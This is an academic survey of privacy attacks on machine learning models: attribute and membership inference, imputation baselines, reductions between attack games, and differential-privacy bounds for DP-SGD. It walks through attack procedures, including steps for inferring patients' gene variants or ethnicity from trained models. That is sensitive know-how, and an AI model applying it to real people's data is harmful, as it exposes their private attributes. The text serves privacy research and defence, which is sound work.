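Their example was warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, account for part of the difference, so researchers have built models that predict the dose from these genes along with age, height, weight, race and medical history. Fredrikson and colleagues trained a linear regression model of this kind on 2,644 patients. Their attacker has the model, knows the dose a patient actually takes and some of the patient's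 other details, and wants to learn a gene variant. She proceeds as follows:

1. She lists every complete record that fits what she knows, trying each possible variant and each possible value of anything else she is missing.
2. She runs the model on each record to get a predicted dose.
3. She gives each record a weight, which is the probability of the patient's real dose given the predicted one, multiplied by how common the record's values are in the population. For the probability she needs the model's typical error, which researchers often publish with the model.
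4. She adds up the weights for each variant and names the variant with the largest total.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 60% of people have variant A and 40% have variant B. For one patient, the model predicts 30 mg a week with A and 45 mg with B, with a typical error of 10 mg, and the patient actually takes 42 mg. If the errors follow a bell curve, that dose is about twice as likely under B as under A. This outweighs A's greater frequency, so the attacker guesses B with 57% confidence.

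For VKORC1, the attacker was right about 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. For CYP2C9, the attack did no better than the same guessing strategy, which was right for 75% of patients.

Fredrikson and colleagues also ran the VKORC1 attack on 853 patients whose records they had not used for training, and it was only about 3 points less accurate. An attacker could therefore have achieved most of the 22-point gain against a patient who had refused to take part in the study. An attacker who knew a patient's race could probably also have beaten the 36% baseline without any model, because VKORC1 variants are much more common in some ancestry groups than in others. When Fredrikson and colleagues trained a separate model on the patient data specifically to predict the variant, it was about 5 points more accurate than the attack.

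### What overfitting adds

The 3-point difference between training patients and other patients is an example of what Yeom and colleagues call attribute advantage, and they worked out how large it should be for this type of attack. The difference comes from overfitting, meaning that a model makes smaller errors on its training data than on new data.

Take an attribute with two equally likely values, and let τ be its influence, the amount by which the model's prediction changes when the attribute changes. As in the attack on linear models by Diana, Marfoq and colleagues, the attacker picks the value whose prediction is closer to the true outcome, and goes wrong only when the model's error moves the outcome more than τ/2 towards the wrong prediction. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, her success rate is

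½ + ½ erf(τ / (2√2 σ)),

where the error function erf(x/√2) gives the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls within x standard deviations of its mean. Let σ_S be the standard deviation of the errors on the training data and σ_D the standard deviation on new data. Subtracting one success rate from the other gives the extra exposure of people in the training set:

½ [erf(τ / (2√2 σ_S)) − erf(τ / (2√2 σ_D))].

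With τ = 1, σ_S = 0.5 and σ_D = 1, the attacker is right about 84% of the time for people in the training set and 69% of the time for everyone else, a gap of about 15 percentage points. The next table holds the two errors fixed and varies the influence.

| Influence τ | Success on training records | Success on new records | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 52% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 84% | 69% | 0.15 |
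| 2 | 98% | 84% | 0.14 |
| 4 | 99.997% | 98% | 0.02 |
| 6 | 100% | 99.9% | 0.001 |

When τ is very small, the two predictions are almost the same and the attacker is guessing in both groups. When τ is very large, the errors in both groups are too small to cause many wrong guesses, and she is right about nearly everyone. The gap in accuracy is widest, at about 0.16, when τ is about 1.4. For a fair binary attribute, the gap cannot exceed ½, because the attacker's accuracy is at most 100% on training records and at least 50% on the rest. If the model does not overfit, the gap is zero.

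Yeom and colleagues tested the attack on warfarin data and found that the gap widened as the models overfitted more. On a Netflix dataset, where the attribute was whether a user had rated a particular film, the attack failed. They could not vary overfitting and influence separately there, so the rise and fall of the gap with τ remains a theoretical prediction.

Attribute advantage leaves out some of what an attacker can infer from a model. In the bottom row of the table, the model with τ = 6 lets an attacker infer the attribute of practically anyone, yet its attribute advantage is close to zero.

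### Attacks on classifiers

Many models predict a category rather than a number, so the attacker cannot see how far off a prediction is. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, 2022) presents two attacks designed for this case. Both need only black-box access and assume the attacker knows the record's true label.

In the confidence-based attack, the attacker runs the model on the record with each possible value of the attribute. If only one value produces the true label, she picks that value. If several do, she picks the one that gives the most confident prediction. If none do, she picks the one that gives the least confident wrong prediction. The idea is that the model was trained on the true record and so should do best on it.

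The label-only attack doesn't use confidence scores, so blurring or withholding them is no defence against it. The attacker collects the records for which exactly one value of the attribute led the target model to predict the true label, and assumes that this value is correct. She then trains her own model on these records to predict the attribute from the other features and the label, and uses it on everyone.

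Mehnaz and colleagues compared both attacks with a version of Fredrikson's method for classifiers and with simply guessing the most common value every time. The table shows the percentage of records each method got right when the target model was a decision tree.

| Training data and attribute | Most common value | Fredrikson's method | Confidence-based | Label-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census, married or single | 52 | 61 | 70 | 70 |
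| Social survey, watched an X-rated film | 80 | 78 | 61 | 48 |
| Survey on steak, age group | 28 | 28 | 47 | 40 |

Mehnaz and colleagues point out that accuracy is a poor measure for the film question because only 20% of people answered yes. But the new attacks also did badly by other measures. Of the people the confidence-based attack classified as having watched such a film, 25% had done so, only 5 points above the share in the whole survey.

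The detailed counts suggest that a simple rule about income explains the census result, which looks much stronger. The model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, so the attacker knows each person's income bracket. The label-only attack on a neural network trained on the same data called everyone above $50,000 married and everyone below it single. Anyone could apply that rule without the network and be right 70% of the time. The attack did discover the rule by querying the network, which would help an attacker who knew nothing about American incomes.

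The attack on this network inferred marital status correctly for 86% of women and 62% of men. By race, it was most accurate for Black people, at 78%. Mehnaz and colleagues call these differences disparate vulnerability and could not find a consistent cause. Because the attack in effect predicted marital status from income, the figures must reflect how closely income tracks marriage in each group. Comparing them with the accuracy of always guessing each group's most common marital status would show whether the attacker gained anything from the network.

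Mehnaz and colleagues also attacked 10,000 census records that they had kept out of the training data, and the attacks worked equally well on those. If the attacks relied on the models having memorised individual records, they should have worked better on the training set.

The steak survey is more worrying. After Mehnaz and colleagues removed incomplete records, only 331 people were left. The decision tree correctly predicted how 96% of them liked their steak, compared with 34% for a neural network, probably because the tree had memorised much of its data. For 75 people, the tree predicted their steak preference correctly only when given one particular age group out of four, and that was their real age group in 72 cases. Ordinary correlations seem unlikely to give such accurate guesses. However, Mehnaz and colleagues did not test how well age could be guessed from the other survey answers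 alone, and the dataset was too small to hold back records for comparison.

### The imputation test

Statisticians have used imputation to fill in missing survey answers since the 1970s, and people don't usually consider it an attack. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, argued that an attack on a model should have to outperform imputation by someone with the same background data.

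Jayaraman and Evans built two large datasets for the test. Texas-100X has records on 925,128 hospital patients, and the target model predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. Census19 resembles the Adult data but is larger and more recent, with 1,676,013 records from 2019, and the target model predicts whether a person earns more than $90,000. For each dataset, they trained a neural network on 50,000 records. The imputer was another neural network, trained on separate records to predict the sensitive attribute from the other features.

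They first compared plain accuracy on four attributes, two from each dataset. In three of the four tests, the attacks by Yeom and colleagues and by Mehnaz and colleagues were less accurate than always guessing the most common value. The best attack multiplied the imputer's probability for each value by the target model's confidence in the true label. It correctly inferred 74% of patients' ethnicities, compared with 72% for imputation alone, and 83% of races in the census, compared with 82%.

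The largest gain was for gender in the census, where the best attack reached 64% and imputation 59%. This gap may partly reflect an uneven comparison, because imputation as Jayaraman and Evans define it uses a person's other features but not the label, while the attack uses both. The label is income, which is related to gender, so imputation that also used income might close some of the gap.

An attacker may only want to identify a few members of a minority group with high confidence, not classify everyone. Jayaraman and Evans therefore had each attacker rank 10,000 people from the training set and name the 100 most likely to be Hispanic (in the Texas data) or Asian (in the census data). They measured precision, the share of those 100 who actually belonged to the group. Choosing people at random would give a precision of 28% in the Texas data and 6% in the census data.

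They also varied how many records the attacker already had. The table gives the precision, in percent, when those records came from the same population as the training data. The combined attacks use a decision tree to merge the imputer's output with a signal from the model.

| Data | Attacker's own records | Imputation | Imputation plus black-box | White-box alone | Imputation plus white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
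| Texas | 5,000 | 62 | 60 | 49 | 64 |
| | 500 | 39 | 42 | 52 | 51 |
| | 50 | 24 | 33 | 47 | 50 |
| Census | 5,000 | 91 | 89 | 85 | 87 |
| | 500 | 25 | 27 | 82 | 85 |
| | 50 | 55 | 60 | 67 | 73 |

The black-box attack alone did no better than naming at random, with a precision of 28% on the Texas data and 5% on the census data. Adding it to imputation made little difference, and most of the improvements were within the margin of error.

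Black-box access adds little because the confidence in the true label that the attacker sees when she fills in "Hispanic" mostly reflects how easy the patient's procedure is to predict from the rest of the record. In the Texas data, confidence was only slightly correlated with ethnicity. When Jayaraman and Evans gave a decision tree both the model's confidence and the imputer's output, the trained tree made almost no use of the model's confidence. An attacker with enough records of her own can also learn any general relationship between ethnicity and the other features directly from those records, without a model built to predict surgery.

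### Looking inside the network

The white-box attack uses the activations of the model's neurons, which are the numbers they output when the model processes a record. The attacker starts with her own patient records, for which she knows everyone's ethnicity. She changes the ethnicity of every non-Hispanic patient to Hispanic, runs all the records through the target model, and looks for neurons that respond more strongly to the patients who were originally Hispanic. Because every record now lists the same ethnicity, these neurons must be responding to other features that tend to go with being Hispanic.

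She picks the ten neurons with the strongest correlation and combines their activations into a score. Then she fills in "Hispanic" for each person she wants to attack, runs the record through the model and computes the score. The correlations are modest, and the best neuron in the Texas model reaches only 0.39, but the ten neurons are informative together.

With 5,000 records, this attack was no better than imputation. With 50 records from Texas, imputation did worse than naming patients at random, while the white-box attack had a precision of 47%. The network had learned from 50,000 patients how features go together, and the attacker needed only a few examples to find which neurons had learned the pattern. The white-box attack also had an advantage when the attacker's sample was biased. With 5,000 records from only the hospitals with the fewest patients, imputation's precision fell to 44%,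 while the white-box attack's stayed at 49%.

The most dramatic result is less convincing. With 500 census records, the white-box attack reached 82% and imputation only 25%. But imputation reached 55% with 50 records, so an attacker with 500 could have done much better by using only 50 of them. The imputer must have been poorly trained on the 500 records, and a good statistician would probably have narrowed the gap. Still, 82% is a large improvement over 55%.

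The attack could also find Hispanic patients whom imputation missed. Jayaraman and Evans looked at patients who seemed unlikely to be Hispanic based on an imputer with 5,000 records but very likely based on the neurons. Of about 76 such patients among the 10,000, 39 were Hispanic, or about half, compared with 28% of the whole group. An attacker who acted on these guesses would still be wrong about half the time.

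To test whether the attack relied on what the network had learned about these particular patients, Jayaraman and Evans removed the 39 from the training data and trained the model again. About 23 of them were still exposed, and 11 patients who had been safe before became exposed. Jayaraman and Evans concluded that the attack exploits patterns in the population and would work about as well on people outside the training set. The retraining test supports this for most of the 39. The other 16 or so are ambiguous, because either random variation between training runs or some leakage from their own records could explain the change.

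Jayaraman and Evans also compared the white-box attack on training members and outsiders, and found it about equally precise on both. They report this comparison only for models trained with differential privacy at ε = 1, which is supposed to hide whether a record was in the training set, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary models.

Differential privacy did not stop the attack. With 5,000 census records, the white-box attack's precision was 88% with it and 85% without it. This is compatible with the guarantee, which limits each record's influence but allows a model to learn what many records have in common. Yeom and colleagues' bound on attribute advantage likewise limits the gap between members and outsiders, which was near zero in this attack.

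Fredrikson and colleagues, however, found that differential privacy with ε of 1 or less largely prevented their attack. At ε = 1, the attacker guessed VKORC1 only about 5 points better than by always guessing the most common variant. The difference may come from the amount of data. They had data on only 2,644 patients, and the noise needed to hide one patient among so few also damaged what the model had learned about genes and doses. In their simulated clinical trials, using models with ε of 5 or less to set doses raised the risk of death by up to 26% compared with giving every patient the same starting dose. The census model was trained on 50,000 people and was still 86% accurate with differential privacy. Data size cannot be the whole explanation, because differential privacy cut the Texas model's accuracy on new patients from 46% to 30%, yet the white-box attack worked as well as before.

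### Is a population pattern a leak?

Researchers disagree about whether a model violates anyone's privacy when an attacker learns a general pattern from it and uses that pattern to guess people's attributes. Jayaraman and Evans cite Frank McSherry for the view that such inference is just science, and Graham Cormode for the view that it can be a privacy risk even to people whose data nobody used.

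The case for calling such inference science starts with the patient who refused to join the warfarin study. The published model exposes her VKORC1 variant almost as much as it exposes the participants', even though nobody had her data to mishandle. She is exposed because genes affect doses, which any competent study would have found. If this counts as a breach of her privacy, then so does most medical research, and the breach gets worse as the research gets more accurate. The warfarin trials also suggest how much preventing such inferences could harm patients, because a model that hides the connection between genes and doses cannot use it to choose a safe dose. Yeom and colleagues left general patterns out of their measure for a similar reason.

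The counterargument is that inferring a person's ethnicity or illness harms her no less when the attacker relies on a general pattern. In some ways she is worse off, because she could have kept her own record out of the training data but not everyone else's. It also matters whether the pattern was already public. A model that lets people infer marriage from income tells them little that they could not find in official statistics. A hospital network's model may contain patterns that outsiders have no data to discover, in which case releasing it makes the inference possible. In the Texas experiment, access to the model roughly doubled the precision of an attacker with 50 records, from 24% to 47%.

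Much of this disagreement goes away once the decision that the measurement should inform is clear. Someone deciding whether to contribute her record needs to know how much more joining the training set would expose her, which is the gap that Yeom and colleagues measure. A hospital deciding whether to publish a model needs to know how much better attackers would do with it than without it, which requires an imputation baseline with a realistic amount of background data. A small difference on one measure does not imply a small difference on the other. Experiments cannot settle the remaining dispute over whether the hospital owes anything to people who never gave it their data.

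The attribute game assumes that the attacker already has every other record in the training set, so she can work out the general patterns before she sees the model. Any bound on how much the model helps her is therefore a bound on what it reveals about one person's record. It does not limit what a less informed attacker could learn about the population, and therefore about that person.

### The baseline in recent work

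Some recent work compares how well an attacker does with how well she could have guessed without the model's output. The 2025 bounds from Kulynych and colleagues, for example, limit how far her success can exceed that of her best guess. Other work uses different measures.

*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on when attribute inference reduces to imputation, but its main measure of leakage does not include a baseline. The attacker sees a model's answer about a user, such as a recommendation to take insulin, and knows all but one of the user's attributes, such as body mass index. The user need not be in the training data. The paper measures the range of values of the missing attribute that would have produced the same answer. Its defence adds noise to the input many times and gives the model's most frequent answer, which widened the median range from 23.5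 to about 30.

A wider range leaves the attacker with more possibilities, but its width does not show how much she learned. Most people's body mass index is between 18 and 40, so she learns almost nothing from an answer compatible with anything from 15 to 45, but a great deal from one compatible with anything from 35 to 65. To measure what the answer added, we would have to compare her guess with the one she would have made from the user's age, sex and height.

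In *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) surveyed 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations, such as a list of the features that mattered most to a prediction. They argue that the baseline for such an attack should be an attacker with the same method, background knowledge and number of queries who sees the predictions but not the explanations. This baseline measures what explanations add to predictions, rather than what a model reveals beyond ordinary correlations. They note that many studies also change the attack method, which makes it impossible to tell how much the explanation contributed.

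Comparing an attack's accuracy with and without explanations is the right test for a company deciding whether to add explanations to a service it already offers. It does not show whether the service reveals more than imputation would. If imputation, which doesn't use the model, is right 70% of the time, an attack that improves from 55% to 65% with explanations is still less accurate.

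## Is attribute inference harder to carry out than membership inference?

Membership inference and attribute inference both depend on the traces a record leaves in a model, so an attack that works for one should help somewhat with the other. Yeom and colleagues proved that an attacker can convert either attack into the other, although she may lose most of her advantage if she starts with a membership attack.

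In their version of the games, a challenger trains a model on records drawn at random from a population. He then tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a record from the training set or draw a fresh one from the population. The membership attacker sees the whole record and has to say which source it came from. Her advantage is the share of training records she calls members minus the share of fresh records she calls members. Attribute advantage, as before, is the attacker's success rate on training records minus her success rate on fresh ones.

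### Turning one attack into the other

Suppose an attacker has a method for guessing an attribute and wants to know whether a complete record was in the training set. She runs the method on the record with the attribute hidden and says "member" if the guess matches the real value. She then says "member" for training records exactly as often as the method guesses correctly on them, and likewise for fresh records. Her membership advantage therefore equals her attribute advantage.

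This may not be the best membership attack. The overfitted linear model from the previous section had a typical error of 0.5 on training data and 1 on new data. For an attribute with an influence of 1, the attribute advantage was 0.15, so this attack's membership advantage is also 0.15. But the attacker could instead ignore the attribute and call a record a member whenever the model's error on it is smaller than 0.68. She would call 83% of training records and 50% of new ones members, for an advantage of 0.32.

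Conversely, suppose she has a membership attack and the attribute has m possible values. She fills in a value at random and runs the membership attack on the completed record. If the answer is "member", she names that value, and otherwise she gives no answer. She can only be right if she picked the real value, which has probability 1/m. In that case she has run the membership attack on the real record, where it works as well as usual. Both of her success rates, and therefore her advantage, are 1/m times those of the membership attack. A membership advantage of 0.32 becomes an attribute advantage of 0.16 for a yes/no attribute and 0.004 for one of 73 ages.

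The proof does not use the membership attack's answers for the wrong values, because the membership game provides no information about them. The outsiders in that game are other people, not the same man with a different age. If the attack could also reject the wrong ages, the attacker could test them all and would lose much less.

Yeom and colleagues tried an improved attacker who tests every value and, if several pass, names the one that is most common in the population. She did better than the ordinary attribute attack on both the warfarin and Netflix data. Compared with testing one random value, she did much better on the warfarin data but often slightly worse on the Netflix data. Some of her success may be due to how they measured it. She gives no answer when no value passes, which should happen more often with fresh records. Each refusal on a fresh record counts as a failure, which raises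 her measured advantage.

### What the baseline changes

An attacker who can refuse to answer may gain an attribute advantage even when the model contains no information about the attribute. Suppose the bank deletes the age column before training. The model then can't reveal any more about a customer's age than his other details do, but a membership attack may still work. If it does, the attacker who tests one random age gets 1/m of the membership attack's advantage, because she answers more often for training records than for fresh ones. She has learned that the customer was in the training set, but nothing about his age.

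The alternative measure compares the attacker with the best guesser who lacks the model, and by that measure she gains no advantage this way. She is right at most 1/m of the time, and the best guess without the model is right at least that often. No method could turn every membership attack into an attribute attack that beats this guesser, since the bank's model might leak membership completely without leaking age.

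An attribute attack that beats the best guess made without the model can still be converted into a membership attack. Let a be the attribute attacker's success rate on training records, c her success rate on fresh records, and g the success rate of the best guess without the model. A fresh record had no influence on the model, so the model doesn't help someone who already knows the population guess that record's attribute, and c is at most g. The membership advantage a − c is therefore at least a − g. Yeom and colleagues stated their results only for their own measure and left the alternative to future work, but this bound follows directly from their definitions.

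The argument depends on the guesser knowing the population. Jayaraman and Evans's attacker had only 50 patient records and did not know it well, and much of what she gained from the model was knowledge of general patterns. An attacker with little background data may therefore find it easier to infer someone's attribute from a model than to find out whether that person's record was used to train it.

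### Relations among the games

Salem and colleagues organised results of this kind for five types of attack. In their terms, one game reduces to another if any attack on the second provides an attack on the first with at least a fixed fraction of its advantage. A limit on the attacker's advantage in one game then implies a limit in the other. These are the relations that matter most here:

| A limit on advantage in | Limits advantage in | Terms |
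|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Attribute inference | Same limit |
| Attribute inference | Membership inference | Limit is m times as high; the known values and the attribute must together determine the record |
| Telling neighbouring datasets apart, with the attacker choosing the datasets | Membership inference, and so attribute inference | Same limit |
| Membership inference | Reconstruction of a whole record | No general limit |

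Salem and colleagues conclude that it is easier to protect a model against attribute inference than against membership inference. They also warn that a reduction can be misleading when the fraction is small. If the fraction is 1/73, as it is for one of 73 ages, a limit of 0.02 on the attribute advantage would limit the membership advantage to 1.46, which has no effect because an advantage can't exceed 1.

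Recovering a whole record should be harder than recognising one. The last row departs from this because the attacker in the reconstruction game knows every other training record, while the attacker in this membership game knows only the population. When Salem and colleagues gave both attackers the same knowledge, the expected relation held. An attacker who can work out with probability γ which of two equally likely records was in the training set has an advantage of at least 2γ − 1 in the replace-one membership test. Inferring an attribute with two equally likely values is a special case.

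*A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) shows that, under some conditions, a membership test is enough to recover whole records. In the game it studies, the attacker designs the population and draws a long list of candidate records from it. The challenger picks the training records at random from that list, and the attacker runs the membership test on every candidate. With 1,000 training records and a list of 100 million candidates, a test that wrongly accepts a non-member about once in 10 billion tries has only about a 1% chance of accepting any non-member on the list, so everything the attacker recovers is almost certainly real training data. Levi and Dagan note that the conversion fails in general when the attacker cannot choose the population.

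An attribute attacker has a much shorter list, with one candidate for each possible value. But the candidates are nearly identical, so the wrong ones may be much harder to reject.

### Near neighbours

In *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2021), Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether membership attacks can tell a training record from a slightly altered copy. The paper develops an idea from the shorter *On Inferring Training Data Attributes in Machine Learning Models* (2019). In its stricter membership game, the challenger shows the attacker either a training record or a record within a small distance of it, and the attacker must say which.

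A membership inference attack can provably succeed at telling training records from random other records and fail completely at telling them from close neighbours. For example, a model might give every record close to a training record the same label as that training record. An attacker who says "member" whenever the model gets the label right does well when the non-members are random records, but she gives the same answer for a training record and its neighbours.

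They also argued that any successful attribute attack implies success in the stricter game, provided the altered records are as plausible as the originals. Otherwise, an attacker could spot an altered record because it looks odd, without using the model. Their general proof has a gap, because it assumes the records look alike to someone who doesn't see the model, then applies that assumption to an attacker who does. But the conclusion still holds for yes/no attributes, the case that matters most, because using the model to name the real value means telling the real record from a copy with the other value.

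Zhao and colleagues experimented on versions of Location and Purchase, the records of visits and shopping that Lyu and Chen also used. Each person's record has several hundred yes/no entries. They also used CIFAR, a collection of photographs, and reduced each photograph to 50 numbers. They sorted the shoppers into between 2 and 100 classes and trained models, mostly small neural networks, to predict the class.

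Zhao and colleagues ran five membership attacks. One uses the model's loss on the record, one uses its highest confidence score, and one uses a classifier trained with shadow models, which imitate the target model. The other two use the internal workings of models trained by federated learning. The attacks generally did better when the non-members were further from the training data. Because real non-members were mostly far away, Zhao and colleagues created closer ones by altering training records. When fewer than five entries differed, the confidence attack had an AUROC below 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing. On the Location dataset, the loss attack was close to guessing when one to three entries differed and reached about 0.7 when ten did.

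These attacks may have failed on close neighbours because nobody had designed them to recognise such records. To test this, Zhao and colleagues retrained the shadow-model attack with altered records among its examples. It still did no better than chance on close neighbours, and it got worse at recognising distant outsiders. They retrained only one attack, but the result suggests that the problem is more than a lack of suitable examples.

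### How much the attribute attacks recovered

Zhao and colleagues turned the loss, confidence and shadow-model attacks into attribute attacks. The attacker tries every combination of the missing values and picks the one that looks most like a training record. In the main test, they hid the 15 most informative entries for each person, or 5 of the 50 numbers for each photograph, and required the attacker to get them all right. They also tried hiding a single entry. In a third test, of approximate inference, the attacker succeeded if her guess was closer to the truth than a random guess is on average, which for 15 yes/no entries means getting at least eight right.

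The table shows the best result among the three attacks. Apart from the AUROC, the figures are advantages in Yeom and colleagues' sense.

| Data | Membership AUROC | All hidden values | One hidden value | Approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.91 | 0.0008 | 0.070 | 0.161 |
| Purchase, 2 classes | 0.58 | 0.00001 | 0.007 | 0.037 |
| Purchase, 20 classes | 0.69 | 0.0067 | 0.058 | 0.054 |
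| Purchase, 100 classes | 0.84 | 0.0051 | 0.092 | 0.131 |
| CIFAR, 100 classes | 0.97 | 0.0008 | not tested | 0.045 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that exact attribute inference is infeasible against classifiers, even ones that leak membership. The near-zero results in their main test are weaker evidence than they look, because the attacker had to pick the right one of 32,768 possible combinations of 15 yes/no entries. The test with one hidden entry is closer to what most people mean by attribute inference, and the attack's advantage there, 0.092, is small but not negligible.

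The attribute advantage of 0.092 is still well below the membership advantage. The confidence attack achieved it on Purchase with 100 classes, where its membership AUROC was 0.708. The AUROC is the average true positive rate over all false positive rates, so it exceeds 0.5 by the attack's average advantage. The best threshold does at least as well as the average, so the membership advantage is at least 0.208. The attacker who tests one random value and often refuses to answer would be guaranteed half of that, 0.104, which is more than the real attribute attack achieved, even though she would know less about people's purchases.

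The approximate attack succeeds more often because small advantages on individual entries add up. If an attacker had a 55% chance of being right about each of 15 entries independently, she would get at least eight right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if she guessed at random. An approximate advantage of 0.161 on Location could come from an improvement of only about 5 percentage points per entry. She wouldn't know which of her guesses were right, so the attack is a smaller threat to someone with one embarrassing purchase than to someone whose general habits are sensitive.

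Overfitting affected the exact and approximate attacks differently. When Zhao and colleagues enlarged the Purchase dataset from 20,000 to 200,000 records, the gap between the model's accuracy on training and new data fell from 37 to 19 percentage points. The approximate attack's advantage fell from 0.118 to 0.026, while the advantage of the exact attack on all 15 entries stayed at about 0.005 or below.

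Yeom and colleagues had found much stronger attribute inference in overfitted models that predict drug doses. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the label. A dose is a precise number, so the attacker can check how close each candidate value of the attribute brings the prediction to the true dose, while a class label gives her less information. The number of features may matter too, since one purchase out of several hundred will rarely change a prediction much.

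Some classifiers are more sensitive to a single value. For some people in the steak survey, the decision tree that Mehnaz and colleagues attacked gave the correct answer only when it was given one particular age group, which was nearly always the person's real one. A worst-case bound has to cover such models, so the poor results of attacks on smoother models do not tighten it.

### Newer membership attacks

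Membership attacks have improved since Zhao and colleagues' experiments. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes likelihood-ratio attacks, in which the attacker compares the losses of models trained with and without a particular record, then judges which group the target model resembles. Unlike an attack that uses one threshold for every record, this method accounts for some records being easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them.

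Membership inference attacks can require a lot of computation. According to *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), the best-known one, LiRA, does little better than guessing when the attacker can train only two shadow models. A newer attack, RMIA, uses one to four shadow models to achieve results comparable to LiRA's.

An attack that works well against ordinary outsiders may still fail to separate near neighbours, but the likelihood-ratio method could easily be adapted to try. Instead of training models with and without a man's record, the attacker could train some on the record with each possible age and see which group the target model most resembles. With four models for each of 73 ages, she would have to train 292 models to attack one person. Even then, she would succeed only if his age had a noticeable effect on the model.

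An attacker who can plant training records might be able to increase that effect. *Truth Serum* (2022) studied planting data to make models leak more, and its experiments included both attribute and membership inference.

Any such attack also needs a check that it is exploiting the person's own record. *SoK: Memorization in General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2023) suggests repeating the attack on a model trained on the same data without the record. If the attack succeeds on the original model and fails on the new one, the original model had memorised the attribute. A successful membership attack shows only that the model memorised something about the record, not what it memorised.

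## How is membership leakage from noisy gradient descent bounded?

Experiments show how well particular attacks work, whereas a bound also covers attacks that nobody has tried. For DP-SGD, Cherubin and colleagues derived a bound on membership inference that fits on one line. In the replace-one membership test, the attacker's advantage is at most about

erf( p√T / (√2 σ) ),

where p is the sampling rate, T is the number of training steps and σ is the noise multiplier. Nothing in the formula depends on the data or the type of model, so a bank could work out its exposure before it starts training.

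### From a secret to two bell curves

Cherubin and colleagues treat training as a channel, which in information theory means anything that turns an input into a noisy output. The input is the secret, which of several candidate records the challenger added to the training set. The output is the series of parameters from the starting values to those after the last update. Each candidate gives the output a different probability distribution, and the attacker has to judge which distribution the output came from. The more these distributions overlap, the less the attacker can learn about which record was added.

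There may be many candidates, and the attacker may think some of them likelier than others. Bayes security β* has to cover all of these cases, because it is based on the worst prior. According to an earlier theorem, this is always a fair choice between two candidates. An attacker who faces a longer list has to rule out every rival of the right record. The model cannot remove a larger share of her errors than it would if she faced only the two candidates that are easiest to tell apart. For a fair choice between two candidates, the advantage equals the total variation distance between the output distributions, so

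β* = 1 − max tv(P₀, P₁),

where the maximum is over all pairs of candidates.

These distributions are still complicated, because each update mixes the target record's gradient with the gradients of everyone else in the batch. Cherubin and colleagues therefore consider an attacker who gets the target's contribution by itself. At step t she sees

Gₜ = bₜḡₜ + noise,

where ḡₜ is the target's clipped gradient, the noise has standard deviation σC in every coordinate, and bₜ is 1 if the record is in the batch (with probability p) and 0 if not. This attacker is at least as well off as one who sees the real updates. She knows all the other records, so she can draw batches of them at random, calculate their gradients, add these to Gₜ and produce updates with exactly the right distribution. Any limit on what she can learn from the Gₜ therefore applies to the real updates too.

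The next difficulty is that batches are sampled at random. The target is either in or out of the batch at each step, so there are 2ᵀ possible patterns over T steps. Each pattern gives the attacker's observations a different Gaussian distribution, and the overall distribution is a weighted mixture of these Gaussians. There is no known tight formula for the distance between two such mixtures, so Cherubin and colleagues replace each mixture with a single Gaussian centred on its average. In the Adult example, this means that the target's gradient, which really appears at full strength in about 30 of 3,816 steps, is treated as appearing in every step at 1/127 of its strength.

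The distance between two Gaussians does have a simple formula. If their centres are a distance d apart and both have standard deviation s in every direction, then

tv = erf( d / (2√2 s) ).

Only the line through the two centres matters, because the noise in every other direction is the same for both. In the earlier coin-toss example, d = 2 and s = 1, and the formula again gives 0.68.

Let Δ be the distance between the two candidates' sequences of clipped gradients. To calculate it, take the distance between the two gradients at each step, square it, add up the squares and take the square root. The centres of the simplified distributions are pΔ apart and the noise is σC, so

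advantage ≤ erf( pΔ / (2√2 σC) ) + the error from simplifying the mixtures.

The same inequality covers attribute inference, with Δ measured between two versions of one record. For membership, clipping keeps the two gradients within 2C of each other. Over T steps, Δ² is at most T(2C)², so Δ ≤ 2C√T. Substituting this into the inequality cancels C and gives the formula for membership. The 2C limit holds at every step for any parameters, so the bound doesn't require knowing the gradients in advance.

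### The Adult example

With batches of 256 from 32,561 records, p is about 0.0079, and 30 epochs take T ≈ 3,816 steps, so p√T ≈ 0.486. Dividing by √2 × 3.51 ≈ 4.96 gives 0.098, and erf(0.098) ≈ 0.11. An attacker who sees every update and has to choose between two equally likely records can therefore be right about 55.5% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

Cherubin and colleagues report a slightly higher advantage, 0.12, for their trained model. The formula gives 0.12 for a training set of about 26,300 records, so they probably held back some of the 32,561 records for testing.

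The number of steps T is the number of epochs divided by p, so p√T equals √(p × epochs). Training for 120 epochs instead of 30 would double the advantage to 0.22. With 30 epochs, doubling the noise multiplier would halve the advantage to about 0.055, and so would using four times as many records with the same batch size.

The bank can also solve the formula for p. Suppose it wants an advantage of no more than 0.02 after 5,000 steps, so that the attacker is right at most 51% of the time. Then p can be at most 0.00035σ. With σ = 3.51, the average batch from the Adult data would have to shrink from 256 records to about 40, and 5,000 steps would be only six epochs.

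Going through differential privacy would give a looser answer. Cherubin and colleagues found that an advantage of about 0.1 on the Adult data corresponded to ε ≈ 0.5, which most people would consider very safe. The general conversion from differential privacy to advantage is

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1),

which for ε = 0.5 and a tiny δ gives only 0.24. The conversion has to hold for every algorithm with that ε, including ones that leak more than DP-SGD does.

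A limit on the advantage also limits how many members an attacker can identify, because her true positive rate can exceed her false positive rate by at most the advantage. If she wrongly flags 10% of non-members, she can correctly flag at most 21% of members. This limit is loose at very low false positive rates, where bounds that use the full trade-off function are tighter.

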